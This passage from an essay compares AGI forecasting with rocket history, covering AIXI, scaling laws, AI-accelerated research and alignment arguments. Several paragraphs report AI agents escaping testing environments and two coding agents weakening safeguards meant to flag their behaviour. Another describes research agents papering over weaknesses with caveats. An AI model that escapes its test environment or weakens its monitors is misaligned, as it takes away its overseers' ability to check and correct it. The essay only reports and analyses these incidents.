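where the sum runs over all the programs that still fit, and V(π, q) is the future reward that policy π would earn if q were the true environment. The formula covers both prediction and planning, and it contains nothing specific to chess, language or any other subject.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

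Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ stands for each computable environment in turn, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the rewards in any environment add up to at most 1. An agent scores highly by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximizes the same weighted sum.

### What AIXI leaves out

No computer can run AIXI. Running it would require determining which programs eventually produce matching output, and no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and runs each for a limited time. This version is computable but far too slow to use. A 100-bit program holds about as much information as a dozen characters of text, and there are 2^100 such programs. A computer that tried a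 billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all, and the agent would have to do this every turn.

Program length also depends on the programming language, or more exactly the reference machine that runs the programs. A rule that takes 10 bits on one machine might take 1,000 on another. For pure prediction, the choice matters less as data accumulate and rule out wrong programs, but an agent that acts may never collect the data that would correct it.

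Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI can behave badly if the reference machine is chosen badly. They constructed a machine that gives a very high weight to one pessimistic hypothesis, in which any departure from a certain policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects some reward from it, so it never tests the hypothesis. A suitable machine can also give a foolish agent a score close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The rocket equation leaves no similar choice open, so two engineers who measure the same exhaust velocity and mass ratio calculate the same speed.

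AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware that can fail or that someone can switch off.

By the test applied earlier to the rocket theorists, Hutter named the two main functions, prediction and planning, but did not specify how to build either. His theory is less useful to a builder than Tsiolkovskiy's cooling jacket, because a builder could at least make a bad jacket and then improve it.

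### The approximation that ran

Joel Veness and four colleagues built a working approximation, described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). They replaced the set of all programs with prediction trees that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. Even trees that look back at most five bits can take 458,330 shapes. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the weighted average over all of them while updating only six nodes for each new bit. For planning, the agent sampled possible futures at random instead of working through every one.

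The program learned several small games, including noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker, without being given their rules. It also learned a version of Pac-Man in which it could sense only part of the maze. After training, it avoided walls, found food and ran from ghosts, but it had not learned to chase them after eating a power pill.

This was a success for a general method, but the method did not lead directly to today's systems. Veness and David Silver, who had also worked on the programme, later worked on DeepMind's neural network, published in 2015, that learned to play 49 Atari games from the images on the screen. Modern language models are also neural networks. They resemble AIXI in one respect, because learning to predict text well is mathematically equivalent to learning to compress it, and AIXI favours short descriptions. But AIXI's formula did not specify their network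 design, training method or number of parameters.

### Scaling laws

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. A loss of 2 means it typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14 per cent.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as the model, its training data and the amount of computation grow. With computation well divided between model size and data, ten times as much reduced the loss by about 11 per cent. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted the formula

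L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor that no amount of either can get below.

The formula helped engineers choose a design. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss was 1.99. Hoffmann's group used a similar amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss was 1.94, and it was the better model, as predicted.

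The formula's constants are less certain than anything in the rocket equation. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the published data in 2024, they got a floor of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. The formula also applies only to similar models trained in similar ways.

The formula leaves a bigger gap between loss and ability. The fall in loss from 1.99 to 1.94 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose by less than one percentage point. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent and Gopher 60. The formula does not predict whether the difference in scores would be one point, seven or twenty.

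One reason some abilities seem to appear suddenly is that many tasks require a long run of correct steps. If an answer needs 30 correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right 90 per cent of the time produces a correct answer only 4 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per token, it succeeds 74 per cent of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some apparently sudden abilities come from smooth progress measured in this all-or-nothing way.

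Engineers can sometimes predict a model's abilities too. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI said it had forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. It also said that some abilities remained hard to forecast.

A change of method can alter the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. On three of four measures, reasoning models brought a jump in performance and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Several changes arrived within a few months of each other, so Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the written steps from that of more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

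### The analogy as an argument

Someone who expects AGI to take decades of engineering because the long-range rocket did would need at least four premises:

- A theory gives numbers that the finished machine must reach.
- The theory came before the machine, so the gap between them measures the engineering.
- Engineers can find the remaining faults only through slow and costly tests.
- Essential components are still missing, and people have to invent them at their usual pace.

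### Target numbers

The A-4's designers used the rocket equation to calculate which combinations of exhaust velocity and mass ratio would reach a target 200 km away, so Thiel's group knew how far its engine fell short.

AI developers can calculate the loss a planned model should reach, but nobody knows what loss would amount to AGI, or whether any would. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a maximum, but no computer can calculate an agent's score, and the score depends on the choice of reference machine.

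Forecasters have tried to fill the gap with time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used to base their forecasts of fully automated coding on time horizons, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they call the method's weaknesses huge, partly because it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be long enough.

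Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that benchmark scores lack equal steps. They can usually rank two models, but one extra point may reflect a huge improvement or a trivial one, whereas one degree on a thermometer means the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. If that is right, even "halfway to AGI" has no clear meaning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

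The analogy therefore fails on target numbers, which rocket engineers had and AGI engineers lack, but this does not show that AGI is far away. Engineers without a target may be further from success than they think, or closer. They can also guide their work by how useful their existing systems are, which rocket builders could hardly do with an engine that exploded.

### Which came first

Tsiolkovskiy published the rocket equation before anyone had flown a liquid-fuel rocket. In deep learning, working systems came first. A neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, eight years before Kaplan's group published its scaling laws. Researchers still cannot explain in detail why large networks generalize as well as they do.

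The rocket's 39-year gap between theory and working vehicle is of little use for forecasting general intelligence. Counting 39 years from AIXI's introduction in 2000 gives 2039, and counting from the scaling laws of 2020 gives 2059. Neither date means much, because nobody is building AIXI and the engineers who found the scaling laws already had working language models. Most of the rocket's 39 years also passed before anyone paid for a serious attempt. AI companies are already spending heavily, so the army's ten years of funded work are a closer parallel than the whole period since 1903.

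### The cost of a test

Flight tests of the A-4 were slow and usually destroyed the rocket. A software engineer can run a test thousands of times, save the program's state just before a fault, and try one change at a time.

A leading laboratory's largest AI training runs take months and enormous amounts of computing power. Scaling laws help because engineers can try ideas on small models and use the results to predict the loss of a large one. Thiel had no comparable rule for combustion, and a small engine that burned well could fail when he enlarged it.

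Some tests have also harmed people outside the laboratory. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) links to another EconoTimes report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped testing environments. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or code editor. If regulators or accidents force developers to test more slowly, software will lose part of its advantage over rockets.

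### AI that does AI research

AI agents now do part of the work of building AI, whereas a rocket could not help design its own pump. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight.

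From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. This is direct evidence of which engineering work was still hard. But OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents between March and October, so the doubling may not reflect improvement in the agents alone.

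OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but researchers would be unlikely to offer so much for agents they found merely convenient.

The best outside evidence on overall speed is about Anthropic, another leading AI company. It comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and it saw no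 obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

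Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. (Taking 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, which is also about 1.7.) The figure surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4 per cent.

They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler methods extend recent trends and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between those methods is weaker support than it looks, because several use the same METR report or Anthropic's own figures. But the trends need only continue for a year or two for the forecast to be right, and the speed-up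 has already exceeded what their earlier model predicted.

By contrast, *How much has discovery accelerated? (2026)*, a METR note published a few months earlier, in August, found no clear acceleration in public records for making algorithms faster. These included two series on how quickly people can train small networks, both with contributions from language models. The discovery of mathematical results and of software vulnerabilities, however, had clearly sped up. The note calls the lack of a clear acceleration in algorithms a puzzle, since researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known result in all five optimization problems they tried. Companies may be getting gains that do not reach public records, or the gains may depend on having many agents and a lot of computing power.

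### Components that may be missing

Reliability may be one engineering problem that theories of general intelligence leave unspecified. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, considers a 50 per cent success rate on a six-hour task essentially useless and prefers to judge models by what they complete 80 per cent of the time. As with the A-4's parts, the probabilities multiply, so three such tasks in a row all succeed one time in eight at 50 per cent and about half the time at 80 per cent.

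Unlike an A-4 in flight, a software agent can try again after a failure. If each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success and a checker catches every failure, the agent will succeed within five attempts about 97 per cent of the time. Retrying works well for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, but badly for a question such as whether a research idea is worth six months of work.

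Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues studied that harder kind of work in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars to spend. The people who wrote the papers reviewed the results and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with more than half their budget unspent. When an automated review found a weakness, they added caveats instead of fixing it.

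Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress, and they recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them. The software around the model, which sets its schedule and requests reviews, may have caused some of the failures. Still, these were failures of judgement, which is harder to train because success takes long to recognize.

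Their essay uses Amdahl's law to explain why one such weakness could matter a great deal. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster, the whole speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

If p, the share of the work being sped up, is one half, a hundredfold speed-up of that share only doubles the overall pace. At 90 per cent the overall gain is a factor of about 9, and at 99 per cent about 50. The A-4 rocket was limited in the same way, since perfect control in 1937 would still have left it without an engine. The formula does not give the value of p, which has been rising as agents take on more of the work.

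The essay also warns of bottlenecks, such as electricity supply for data centres, that nobody recognizes until they stop progress. The A-4's break-ups during descent were a bottleneck of this kind. So METR's failure to find an obvious obstacle is reassuring only about obstacles people can already see.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel named learning on the job as another possible gap. A new employee picks up unfamiliar software without a special course. AI companies were instead paying other firms to build practice environments for web browsers, spreadsheets and other tools, so that they could train models in each skill in advance. Patel argued that this effort made sense only if models would not soon learn for themselves, in which case AGI was not close.

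The choice may be less stark. Rockets flew with Thiel's eighteen cups, even though the cups were an awkward substitute for a single large injector. Similarly, training skills one by one could make AI capable enough to help invent a better method, at least for skills whose results a computer can check. Patel has since shortened his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

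### Yudkowsky's rocket without Newton

People have also used rocket history in arguments about whether a powerful AI system could be controlled. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the mathematics of AI safety, compared its work to planning a Moon landing. Its *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* distinguishes "rocket alignment", the technical work of getting the rocket to its landing site, from choosing that site and reaching escape velocity safely.

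Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) extends the comparison into a dialogue set in an imaginary world where people can build flying machines but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, a researcher, explains that nobody knows where to point a rocket to reach the Moon, even if the engine works perfectly. She therefore studies a simpler case, a cannonball fired so fast that it circles the Earth. She does not expect anyone to fire one, but she argues that people who cannot solve the simple case do not understand the real one.

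The dialogue reverses the history of the A-4, whose designers had Newton's mechanics from the start but lacked engines, pumps and accurate instruments. Yudkowsky therefore set it in an invented world, which he uses to explain a kind of problem. The dialogue gives no evidence that AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is a problem of this kind.

Rocket engineers sometimes succeeded without an adequate theory. The builders of the F-1 engine fixed its unstable combustion by running about 2,000 tests, although they could not calculate a solution. A similar approach might work for AI if people can survive the failures and learn from them. Those who share Yudkowsky's concern reply that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong aims might leave no chance to try again, and this claim cannot be tested against the history of rockets.

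Current AI systems support one part of the comparison, that making a system powerful and directing it are separate achievements. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. Alignment is therefore unsolved even for systems that already work, but this does not show that the solution is mathematical. MIRI's leaders have judged that their own research efforts failed.

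### AI Impacts and the sudden jump

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* uses rockets to study how often a technology leaps ahead of its past trend, which bears on whether AGI might arrive abruptly. It tracks the fastest speed at which anyone could have carried a weapon across the Atlantic. The Lockheed Constellation, an airliner, reached 288 knots in 1945, and the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, reached about 10,000 knots in 1957. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at least 100.

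The R-7 was far ahead of either trend, but the number of years depends heavily on which trend one chooses. Speed grew by nearly 4 per cent a year between the first non-stop flight in 1919 and the Constellation. At that rate, the R-7 was about 80 years early instead of 500.

The chart also leaves out earlier work. In 1942 the A-4 flew at about 2,900 knots, ten times as fast as the Constellation, but it does not appear because it could not cross the Atlantic. Rockets then improved for fifteen years without changing the chart's line. A milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher has a similar threshold, because a company that still needs its human researchers for one essential task has not reached it, however much of the other work its agents do.
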